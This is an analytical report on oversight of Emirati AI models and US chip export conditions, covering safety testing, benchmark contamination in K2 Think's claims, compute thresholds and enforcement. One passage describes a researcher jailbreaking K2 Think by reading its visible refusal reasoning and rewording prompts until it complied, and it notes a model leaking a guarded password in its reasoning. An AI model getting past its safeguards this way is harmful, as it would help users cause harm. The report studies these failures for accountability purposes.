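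IFM's published tests also measured the wrong thing for a downloadable model. They show how often the model refuses, but anyone with the weights can retrain it not to refuse, usually at low cost. The model's abilities without those refusals matter more. To measure them, a tester would remove the refusals and then check whether the model helps a beginner complete dangerous steps that a search engine would not. G42's thresholds concern this kind of ability.

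TII left most safeguards to its users. In the model card it published with Falcon 180B in 2023, TII warned that the model would repeat stereotypes and biases from the web, and recommended that anyone who put it into a product add guardrails. Many developers of open models did the same at the time.

G42 also builds tests for other people's models. One of its leaderboards ranks models by safety, using a test suite from its subsidiary Inception, according to Fast Company Middle East. Another, AraGen, scores Arabic answers on six qualities, including honesty and harmlessness. G42 describes this work as its part in "independent AI evaluation". The tests fill a gap, since few good ones exist in Arabic, but Inception also helped to make the Arabic model Jais, so the evaluation is not independent when Inception's leaderboard ranks its own models.

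### How researchers in Zurich corrected K2 Think

The best example of independent scrutiny so far concerns mathematics. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the K2 Think model matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. Within days, a group at the Swiss university ETH Zurich published a rebuttal, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), which raised four main objections.

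1. The model had seen many of the questions. About half of the problems in Omni-MATH-HARD, one of the four mathematics tests, were in its training data. The group found a similar but smaller overlap for a programming test.
2. The comparison was uneven. For each question, a second model wrote a plan, K2 Think produced three answers, and another model picked the best one. The competing models had a single attempt and no help.
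3. The headline figure gave most weight to the compromised test. Cheng and colleagues averaged over questions, not over tests. Omni-MATH-HARD has 173 questions and the other three tests have 30 each, so it accounted for 173 of 263, or 66% of the score. If the model had seen half of those 173, it had seen about a third of all the questions behind the headline.
4. Some competitors' scores were too low. For instance, the developers had run GPT-OSS at a medium setting for reasoning effort when a higher one was available.

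The second and third objections are easy to confirm because the K2 Think paper describes the three attempts, the outside models and the weighting. The Zurich group also ran its own tests and found that K2 Think was competent but did not match the leading models.

The developers came closest to replying four months later, when MBZUAI announced K2 Think V2. MBZUAI said it had removed the questions in its main evaluation tests from the new training data, and it also gave results from Artificial Analysis. The announcement does not mention the Zurich group, but it addresses the most serious objection.

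This correction was possible because IFM had trained K2 Think only on public datasets and had named them, so the critics could search them for the test questions. If a closed developer had made the same mistake, outsiders could only have suspected it from odd scores. The Zurich group meets the criteria of appointment, access and freedom to publish. It couldn't penalise anyone, but embarrassment seems to have been enough to prompt the correction.

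In the same month, security researcher Alex Polyakov of the company Adversa AI got around K2 Think's safeguards within hours of its release, the website Dark Reading reported. The public version displayed the model's reasoning, including the rules that had led it to refuse a request. Polyakov read each rule, rewrote the prompt to avoid it and tried again until the model complied. IFM later found a related weakness in K2-V2. In a test where the model had to guard a password, it sometimes wrote the password in its visible reasoning before correctly refusing to reveal it in the answer.

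Polyakov's test was also independent, but it was one person's attack on one version of a model. It again tested whether the model would refuse, not how much harm the model could help cause.

Artificial Analysis has tested the K2 models more regularly, and one of its safety-relevant measures is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should say it doesn't know. The rate fell from 89% for K2-V2 to 52% for K2 Think V2, and IFM's card for the K2 Horizon flagship implies about 25%. This is a large improvement for anyone who relies on the model for medical or financial facts. It has little bearing on weapons or cyberattacks, where a more accurate model may be more dangerous.

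### Government testers

Several governments have institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Ten members founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The UAE was not a founding member, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks a year earlier. Kenya's membership shows that a country did not need a large AI industry to take part.

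The new federal AI and Data Authority would be the obvious place for an Emirati institute, but testing models is not among its fifteen announced functions. An institute there would also answer to a chairman whose job includes promoting AI, so it would need its own budget and a director he could not dismiss.

Foreign institutes can test Emirati models without waiting for an Emirati institute. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing centre, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek. It had downloaded the weights and run them on its own machines, and it found that attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models far more easily than agents built on American ones. The centre could test K2 Horizon or Falcon the same way without asking anyone in Abu Dhabi. It is unclear whether any government has done so, and institutes do not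 publish all their tests.

### Are the models large enough for foreign safety laws?

Laws in the EU and California use the amount of computation in training to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter for each training token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) go to making a prediction, and about four to working out how to adjust the parameters.

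The answer for the largest K2 Horizon model depends slightly on which parameters and training tokens are counted. The low estimate below uses IFM's count of active parameters. vLLM's *K2-Horizon-375B*, a guide to running the model, gives 26.67 billion, apparently because it includes the tables that turn words into numbers. The high estimate uses that figure and adds the 1.9 trillion tokens from the middle stage of training.

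| Model | Calculation | Operations | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ | Share of California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon flagship, low estimate | 6 × 23.6 billion × 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 24% | 2.4% |
| K2 Horizon flagship, high estimate | 6 × 26.67 billion × 18.9 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 3.0% |
| Falcon 180B | 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 3.8% |

The dense 32-billion-parameter K2 Horizon model took almost twice as much computation to train as the flagship, but still less than half of the EU's threshold. The European Commission's guidelines also count the computation used to generate synthetic training text, and IFM generated about 10 trillion tokens of it. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter. If a model with 100 billion active parameters had generated all the text, that would add 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and both K2 Horizon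 models would remain below the threshold.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties also apply to open models. The Commission can impose them on a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be similarly capable.

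K2 Horizon's larger models face lighter duties in the EU. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but models under a free and open licence such as Apache 2.0 are exempt. IFM must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. For the main stage of training, it has published the data itself. None of these duties would require IFM to test whether K2 Horizon helps people make weapons.

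California's 2025 frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments and any outside evaluators when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not exempt open models, but K2 Horizon would need more than 30 times as much training computation for the law to cover it.

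The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. K2 Horizon's flagship is far more capable than Falcon 180B but took less computation to train, because methods and data had improved over three years. Thresholds are still useful because a developer can calculate the computation before training starts, but can't measure a model's abilities until it exists. If the UAE wrote its own rule, it should set a lower threshold than the EU's, which would miss every model in the table. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would be low enough to include them.

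### The Responsible AI Foundation

G42 and Microsoft launched a Responsible AI Foundation in Abu Dhabi in early 2025. According to Gulf Today, it studies safety methods, bias and ways of explaining what models do, and develops risk assessments, audit tools and designs for external ethics boards. G42 now calls it the Responsible AI Future Foundation, expects it to become one of the largest research institutes of its kind, and describes it as "independent from its founders".

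The foundation is hard to consider independent, given its ties to G42. Its programme lead is Inception, a G42 company. Microsoft, the other founder, owns part of G42, and Microsoft's president sits on G42's board. A G42 director chairs the trustees of MBZUAI, the foundation's research partner. To be independent, the foundation would need a director chosen by someone outside this group and funding that the founders could not cut if they disliked a finding. An endowment that they could not withdraw would help.

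The foundation has no announced right to see G42's unreleased models, test results or incident reports, and no announced power to delay a release or penalise a company. Its researchers can presumably publish general work on bias or Arabic safety tests freely, which may be valuable, especially for languages that American laboratories neglect. It is much less certain that they could publish a paper showing that a G42 product was unsafe.

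It therefore fails the test of appointment, probably fails on access, and has no power to stop anything. G42 could improve this fairly easily by giving the foundation's researchers early access to each new model and a written right to publish their findings. Microsoft is in a good position to ask for both.

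## What conditions has the United States attached to chips and partnerships?

The United States has attached many conditions meant to keep advanced AI chips in the UAE away from China, and several to protect data centres from theft. One reported condition restricts surveillance. No known condition requires anyone to check whether a model trained on the chips is dangerous. Most of these conditions developed in connection with export licences, but since 10 July 2026 G42 has been able to import the chips without a licence.

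### Why Washington has leverage

Nvidia and most other leading designers of AI chips are American, and US export law applies to their products even after they leave the country. An export licence is the US government's permission to ship controlled goods to a named foreign user under stated conditions. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that some of its products would need licences for certain customers in the Middle East, according to Gunia's *Oil-rich Abu Dhabi wants to be an AI leader*. US officials feared that Chinese buyers would get the chips through the region. The US widened its chip controls later that year, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET.

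For more than two years after that, exporters needed a licence to send the best chips to anyone in the UAE. American rules put the country in the same group as Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen. One Emirati official complained to the CSIS researchers about being grouped with "our crazy neighbors".

G42 has no good substitute for American chips. It buys from Cerebras and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, but they are also American and need the same permission to sell to it. China cannot yet make comparable chips in large enough numbers. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that the American lead was the main reason they were willing to give up Chinese AI technology, so Washington would lose much of its influence if Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker, caught up. Slow American approvals also hurt Washington. In 2024, Huawei was citing them to Emirati officials as proof that the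 United States was an unreliable partner.

The UAE has leverage of its own because it offers investment and military help. When the Commerce Department eased its controls in July 2026, it cited the UAE's part in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

### G42's Chinese links

Huawei once supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had pressed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and that the CIA had issued a classified report on Peng Xiao (Fortune, 2023). G42 says that in the same month it sold its stakes in ByteDance and two former Huawei businesses, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. In December Peng Xiao said that G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023), and he told the Financial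 Times that the company could not work with both sides.

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that G42 had active relationships with blacklisted Chinese companies. G42 "categorically" denied the claims of links to China's government and military industry, SpaceWar reported. That July, lawmakers asked the National Intelligence Council for an official assessment of G42's Chinese ties (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024), but no such assessment is public.

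There is reasonable evidence that G42 removed the hardware. Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that company staff had visited G42's sites and watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. Microsoft had an interest in saying so, but it also had a lot to lose if the claim was false. A G42 representative admitted that much of the equipment had already lost considerable value. The share sale is less convincing because the shares reportedly went to Lunate, another firm under Sheikh Tahnoon.

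G42's promises also did not bind other state-linked companies. In February 2024 the telecoms group e& signed a new agreement with Huawei that covered work on its data centres. At the time e& owned 40% of Khazna, the G42 company that builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. Jassem Al Zaabi, a G42 director, chaired e& in 2025.

The most serious allegation came in 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye says the newspaper cited two sources. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, identifies the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17 and says Huawei passed the technology to the Chinese air force. Both accounts rely on the newspaper's report, so they do not confirm it, and the intelligence is not public. G42's categorical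 denial of military links dates from January 2024 and so predates the Financial Times report. If the report is accurate, the transfer happened before G42 promised to leave the Chinese market.

### The Microsoft agreement

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 put Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on G42's board. It also required G42 to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, reportedly including Huawei, according to Gunia. Microsoft said it had consulted both governments closely. Two months later, White House adviser Tarun Chhabra called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, Fortune (2024) reported. The US government had in effect used a private investment to get a foreign company to drop its Chinese suppliers.

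Microsoft and G42 also announced a binding assurance agreement, backed by both governments, on the secure and responsible use of AI. Its text is not public. Press reports cited by CSIS give two of the terms of the deal:

- G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance.
- G42 must ask Microsoft's permission before it shares the technology with other governments or with militaries.

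According to the same reports, the data centres Microsoft operates use military-grade encryption, and US Defense Department contractors audit them for weaknesses that China could exploit.

The surveillance ban is the only known American condition that directly protects people living in the UAE. How much it protects them is unclear because the agreement's definition of surveillance is not public. If a G42 company analysed police camera footage on chips that had nothing to do with Microsoft, the ban would probably not apply. Someone the police had tracked could not sue over a contract between two companies. Microsoft would have to find any breach and cut off a partner in which it owns shares. It has shown some willingness to do this elsewhere. In 2025 it disabled some services for an Israeli military unit, but only after journalists had reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone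 calls.

### The May 2025 agreement and the campus

On 15 May 2025 the two countries' presidents announced an AI partnership in Abu Dhabi. The *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, is only a few paragraphs long. The United States promised to support a large data-centre project that would meet "robust US security standards", and to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in America. The two governments agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress.

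According to the White House, the UAE also promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, bring its national security rules closer to American ones, and prevent the diversion of American technology (quoted in Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) adds that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

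G42 is building a ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Its computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The US and UAE governments also promised tighter checks on customers, many of whom could be foreign because nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE.

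Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, is a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle, with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, but in late October G42 still had not given a date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). On 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) described them as "supposed to be live this year". No announcement of working capacity has followed, so as of early December none of the campus's planned 5,000 megawatts is confirmed to be operating.

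The war with Iran has complicated the plan. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of what they said was the Stargate site. Six people told Reuters that Emirati officials were revising the project. The first phase would probably go ahead with extra protection, and the rest would be spread across the country, partly underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

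Spreading the data centres across many sites would make them harder to destroy, but also much harder for American officials to inspect. Emirati officials are also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including the military's, and would probably be most reluctant to admit foreigners there.

### Chips approved so far

| Date | Recipient | What the United States allowed |
|---|---|---|
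| Late 2024 | A data centre operated by Microsoft | Nvidia H100 chips, according to press reports |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | The equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Microsoft |
| November 2025 | G42 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips |
| July 2026 | G42, its subsidiary Core42, Emirati government agencies and eight American companies | Advanced AI chips without a licence and without a published limit |

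The A100 is several generations older than the GB300, so the figures for Microsoft and G42 are not directly comparable. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) welcomed G42's authorisation on 19 November 2025 as a sign of confidence between the two governments. Times of AI reported that the authorisation depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but these are not public.

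These quantities are small compared with the plans for the campus. If a modern AI chip needs about 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 35,000 chips would use about 90 megawatts, or about 175 megawatts if officials were counting Nvidia's two-processor modules. Either way, G42's allocation could not have filled the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. The full five-gigawatt campus would hold about two million chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 a year, which would fill the campus in four years.

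### What changed in July 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries on 10 July 2026. Most of the others are NATO members and close allies. The UAE is the only country in the group outside the international export-control regimes, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

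The change did not free AI chips for everyone in the UAE. Under the new rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a shipment still needs a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes:

- the UAE's government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces
- G42 and Core42
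- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

MGX is not on the list, but BIS intends to review its licence applications favourably. Other companies can ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser.

The list may be less favorable to Abu Dhabi's model developers than to G42. It excludes state-owned corporations and bodies that receive grants from government agencies. MBZUAI receives an annual government grant, so it might need its own approval to import chips. TII is more likely to count as a government agency because it belongs to ATRC, but the rule does not make clear whether the list covers either institution.

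The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or BIS decides otherwise. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status, with AI Chip Access Limited* (2026) points out that the rule does not define the phrase. If American registration is enough, G42 could set up an American holding company in a few weeks and change little about how it works, though this would at least make it easier for American courts to demand its documents. If BIS requires majority American ownership, Sheikh Tahnoon would have to give up control of the country's most important AI company.

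The rule also weakens licence conditions. Officials cannot attach new ones when a company needs no licence, and section 750.7 of the American export regulations normally releases a company from existing ones once the same goods no longer need a licence. The requirements that came with G42's 35,000 chips may therefore have lapsed in July, unless G42 had also accepted them in a separate agreement.

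In March 2026 American officials promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which announced the July change, cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse. The expiry date also gives G42 a strong reason to comply until April. But these are political commitments, and officials can enforce them mainly by threatening to take G42 off the list.

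Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that Commerce finalised another AI export rule in November. The rule may change these terms again.

### How a chip condition works

Suppose G42 imports 10,000 chips for a data centre in Abu Dhabi and wants to rent half of them to a foreign start-up. The practical effect of the American conditions depends on the answers to five questions.

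1. Who may use the chips? G42 is on the approved list, so it can receive them. The start-up is a harder case, because it would use them over the internet and the chips would never leave Abu Dhabi. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains the limits that remain. A licence is still necessary for chips going to a company with a Chinese parent. One may also be necessary if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese party for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If the start-up had a hidden Chinese owner and was training a shopping assistant, this second rule would probably not stop it.
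2. Who operates the data centre? The 2024 licence covered a site that Microsoft ran, so an American company controlled the accounts and the American government could hold it responsible. Since July 2026 G42 has been able to receive and run the chips itself.
3. What does the operator record? G42 documents that the CSIS researchers saw listed record-keeping and security monitoring among the American licence requirements. Useful records would show where each chip is, who entered the building, which customer ran each job and how long it took.
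4. Who inspects? The same documents mention "conformity inspections", and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. An officer can compare serial numbers with shipping papers and see whether all 10,000 chips are there. But looking at a rack does not show who is using it from abroad. For that the officer needs the records, which G42 keeps.
5. What does a breach cost? Under the earlier licence requirements, G42 had to tell BIS if it broke the terms. American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a breach involving $1 billion of chips could cost $2 billion. People who deliberately break the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. G42 would probably fear the loss of future chips even more, because a data centre that cannot buy new ones is out of date within a few years.

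### G42's own compliance system

G42 runs regulated chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, which it says it developed under the guidance of both governments. According to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Announces Assurance Framework To Secure Advanced US AI Chips*, the system includes staff screening, continuous monitoring, logs, and controls on physical and digital access, and it keeps regulated work separate from other work. In a November 2025 release, carried by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said the newly approved chips would come under this system.

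G42 is also planning a "common operating picture", which would continuously show where the chips are and how customers use them. Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* describes location checks and cryptographic tracking built into the data centres. In March 2026 the American government said that the Regulated Technology Environment was operational but that G42 and its partners were still exploring the common operating picture.

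Location checks can work without anyone visiting the building. In one design, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 200 kilometres away. This would quickly expose a chip that smugglers had taken to China, but not a Chinese company that rented chips in Abu Dhabi through a front company. G42 has to catch that by checking its customers, and it promises in its documents to give particular attention to those who train frontier models.

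The system would be more valuable to Washington if American officials received the data directly from the chips, because they would no longer have to rely on G42's honesty. If G42 collected the data and sent summaries, it would still be reporting on itself. G42 promises "structured engagement channels with relevant regulatory authorities", which could mean either arrangement.

To the CSIS researchers, many of the security measures looked like standard practice at commercial data centres, and without technical details they could not tell whether the measures would stop a determined state. A G42 executive told them that compliance was costing the company too much and losing it customers to less strict competitors. He wanted the United States to set the same requirements everywhere. He had a commercial motive, but he was right that strict checks in Abu Dhabi achieve less if a Chinese buyer can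 rent similar chips in a neighbouring country.

### Which risks the conditions cover

The table sorts the known terms by purpose. It includes G42's voluntary promises, because American officials have treated some of these as reasons to approve chips. It also includes the earlier licence requirements, although they may no longer bind G42. It leaves out the UAE's promise to finance American data centres, which is purely economic.

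| Term | Origin | Is the text public? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every end user is on the approved list or has a licence | July 2026 rule | Yes | Diversion and espionage |
| Chips for companies with a Chinese parent need a licence | Export regulations | Yes | Diversion and espionage |
| Training models for certain Chinese military and weapons uses may need a licence | Export regulations and 2025 policy | Yes | Diversion and espionage |
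| G42 drops Chinese hardware suppliers | Microsoft deal | No | Diversion and espionage |
| The UAE cuts AI ties with China | May 2025 agreement, as reported | No | Diversion and espionage |
| The campus serves American and approved cloud companies, with customer checks | May 2025 agreement | Summary only | Diversion and espionage |
| G42 tracks where its chips are | G42's planned system | Summary only | Diversion and espionage |
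| G42 asks before sharing technology with other governments or militaries | Microsoft deal, as reported | No | Diversion and espionage; human rights |
| G42 allows inspections, keeps records and reports breaches | Earlier licence requirements | No | Diversion and espionage; model-weight security |
| G42 screens staff, limits access and logs activity | G42's existing system | Summary only | Model-weight security |
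| Microsoft-run sites use strong encryption and undergo security audits | Press reports | No | Model-weight security |
| G42 applies more than 100 US government security controls | G42's voluntary choice | The American catalogue is public, but G42's selection is not | Model-weight security |
| G42 does not use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance | Microsoft deal, as reported | No | Human rights |
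| Both countries deploy AI infrastructure responsibly | May 2025 agreement | Yes, as a general phrase | Safety of models, at most |

Nine of the fourteen terms deal at least partly with diversion and espionage, and the only terms with detailed public texts are among these nine. This is as one would expect, since export controls are meant to keep technology away from rivals.

Model weights are fairly well protected on paper. OpenAI must load its weights onto the servers at Stargate UAE to run its models there, and anyone who copied those files would have the models. The known measures seem designed mainly to stop Chinese spies and outside hackers. They would be less effective against the UAE's own security services, which could pressure employees or demand entry to a building. Sheikh Tahnoon is both the National Security Adviser and the chairman of the company building the site. American companies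 can reduce this risk by running the servers with their own staff and encrypting the weights, but they cannot remove it while the hardware is in Abu Dhabi.

The American conditions do little to protect human rights. The surveillance ban is in a private agreement, and no public American rule stops an Emirati ministry from using its licence-free chips to identify protesters or read messages. The July rule may even have removed a safeguard. Officials normally consider human rights when they review licences for goods that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, but the rule lets Emirati government agencies receive some of these goods without a separate licence.

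The conditions on model safety are by far the weakest. No known condition would require G42 to test a model for dangerous abilities or share the results, although the United States approved enough chips to train a model far larger than any that Abu Dhabi has built. If G42 used its 35,000 chips for a single training run, and each performed 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% utilization, the cluster would perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The run would pass the total for the K2 Horizon flagship in less than a day and California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days.

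A safety condition would fit easily into the existing system, though export officials could reasonably object that safety testing is not their job and that no federal statute requires it of American developers either. G42 should already be able to see from its logs when a customer uses thousands of chips for weeks, which is the clearest sign of a large training run. BIS could require G42 to report any run above a set size and to let the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examine the model before release. It could also make G42's voluntary safety framework binding. G42 will want to renew its approval before April 2027, which gives Washington a good opportunity to ask for these conditions.

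## Are the American overseers independent, and do they enforce the terms?

Abu Dhabi does not appoint or pay the American officials who enforce the chip rules, but those officials answer to a President whose family sold almost half of a cryptocurrency company to a firm tied to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman. The officials are also few, and several of the American companies that could watch G42 more closely have invested in the partnership. Congress has asked many questions since 2025 but obtained few documents. It may obtain more from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

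### The export-control bureau

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has 299 enforcement posts, and 25 of its enforcement officials work overseas. Jeffrey Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs it, gave these figures to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026, four days after BIS eased its controls on the UAE. He said his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked Congress to raise their budget from $122 million to $301 million, which would pay for 669 posts and put 65 officials overseas. BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), so its overseas presence has probably grown. At least one officer works in the UAE.

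One officer may be enough to catch simple smuggling. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in May 2025 that someone could just visit a data centre and count the servers. If 2% of the 35,000 chips approved for G42 had disappeared, an officer who checked the serial numbers of 200 chips, chosen at random, would have a 98% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). But catching a disguised Chinese customer takes people who can read G42's usage records and spot false ones, and they are much scarcer than people who can count servers.

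The quality of the bureau's inspections is also in doubt. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, audited the bureau's "end-use checks", which are visits to foreign buyers to confirm that they have the goods and use them as promised. The audit covered controls on Russia and Belarus, not AI chips. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* found weaknesses that made the bureau less transparent and accountable, according to its summary. The bureau agreed with four of the six recommendations. A year earlier GAO, the audit office of Congress, had found that the bureau had no long-term plan for its workforce.

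In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS's enforcement arm cost $87 million and brought in $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. These are worldwide totals, and they do not show whether anyone has inspected or fined a company in the UAE. David Peters, who heads the enforcement arm, thinks the fines are too low to deter offenders. As of April 2026, the bureau had not published its annual reports for 2024 or 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026), so outsiders have little information about its enforcement.

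BIS expects the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year, according to the Federal Register. That lightens the workload of an agency that Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) described as losing staff and short of policy direction. But each application required the exporter to tell officials about the buyer and the purpose before anything left the country.

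Officials also have to want to enforce a rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of chips the UAE could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule but did not formally do so until November 2026. BIS never enforced it, although the law firm Pillsbury warned in 2026 that it was still legally in effect. There were reasonable objections to the rule, but companies could ignore a binding regulation for 18 months because officials had said they would not apply it.

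### What the companies have at stake

American companies that run servers in Abu Dhabi can see far more than a visiting officer can. They know which customers use their machines, and their engineers would notice many kinds of tampering. They also have a strong interest in stopping theft, because their own models could be stolen.

The American companies have less reason to report a partner. Of the eight that can receive chips in the UAE without a licence, at least four have financial ties to G42 or MGX. Microsoft owns part of G42, MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Oracle co-owns TikTok's American venture with MGX. A company that reported G42 to BIS for breaking the rules might lose a partner, an investor and the use of an expensive site.

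The chip makers also have a lot of money at stake. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), five Democratic senators valued G42's 35,000 chips at more than $1 billion. The preliminary agreement of May 2025 covers 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. At the same price per chip, each year's 500,000 would cost more than $14 billion.

### World Liberty Financial

President Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who later became the President's envoy to the Middle East, and two of Witkoff's sons. On 31 January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Aryam Investment 1, a company tied to Sheikh Tahnoon, had secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The parties signed the deal four days before Trump's inauguration. World Liberty confirmed to Weiss that the sale had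 taken place (*How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto*, 2026).

According to press reports, $187 million went up front to Trump family entities and $31 million to Witkoff family entities. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats, states that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the deal. Peng Xiao was therefore running a company that was asking Washington for chips while helping to direct one that made money for the President's family.

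A separate deal involved MGX. In March 2025 it invested $2 billion in Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. On 1 May Witkoff's son Zach announced that MGX would pay in USD1, World Liberty's new stablecoin, as Bloomberg's *Trump-Tied Stablecoin Used for MGX's $2 Billion Binance Deal* (2025) reported. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, in this case one dollar. The payment could make money for World Liberty as follows:

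1. World Liberty receives $2 billion and issues two billion tokens.
2. MGX gives the tokens to Binance in return for its shares.
3. World Liberty holds the dollars in reserve. It can put them into safe assets, such as short-term government debt, and keep the interest.
4. If Binance cashes in the tokens, World Liberty pays out the dollars and the interest stops.

The Senate Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that, at a yield of 4%, the reserve would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million. At first it was unclear whether World Liberty would earn that much. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had not published what its reserves held, and Omid Malekan of Columbia Business School thought Binance might redeem the tokens quickly. But Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. The deal also raised the total value of USD1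 in circulation from $127 million to over $2.1 billion, so a single Emirati customer accounted for more than nine-tenths of it.

The table sets both deals beside the American decisions that critics connect with them. Most of the dates come from the Senate Democrats.

| Date | Emirati money | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | |
| March 2025 | MGX invests $2 billion in Binance | CFIUS clears G42's purchase of Cerebras shares |
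| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces the payment in USD1 | |
| 8 May 2025 | | The Treasury announces faster screening for known foreign investors |
| 13 to 15 May 2025 | | Commerce drops the Diffusion Rule, the State Department approves $1.4 billion of arms sales, and the two presidents announce the AI partnership |
| 29 May 2025 | | The securities regulator drops its lawsuit against Binance |
| 22 October 2025 | | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao |
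| 19 November 2025 | | Commerce approves up to 35,000 chips for G42 |
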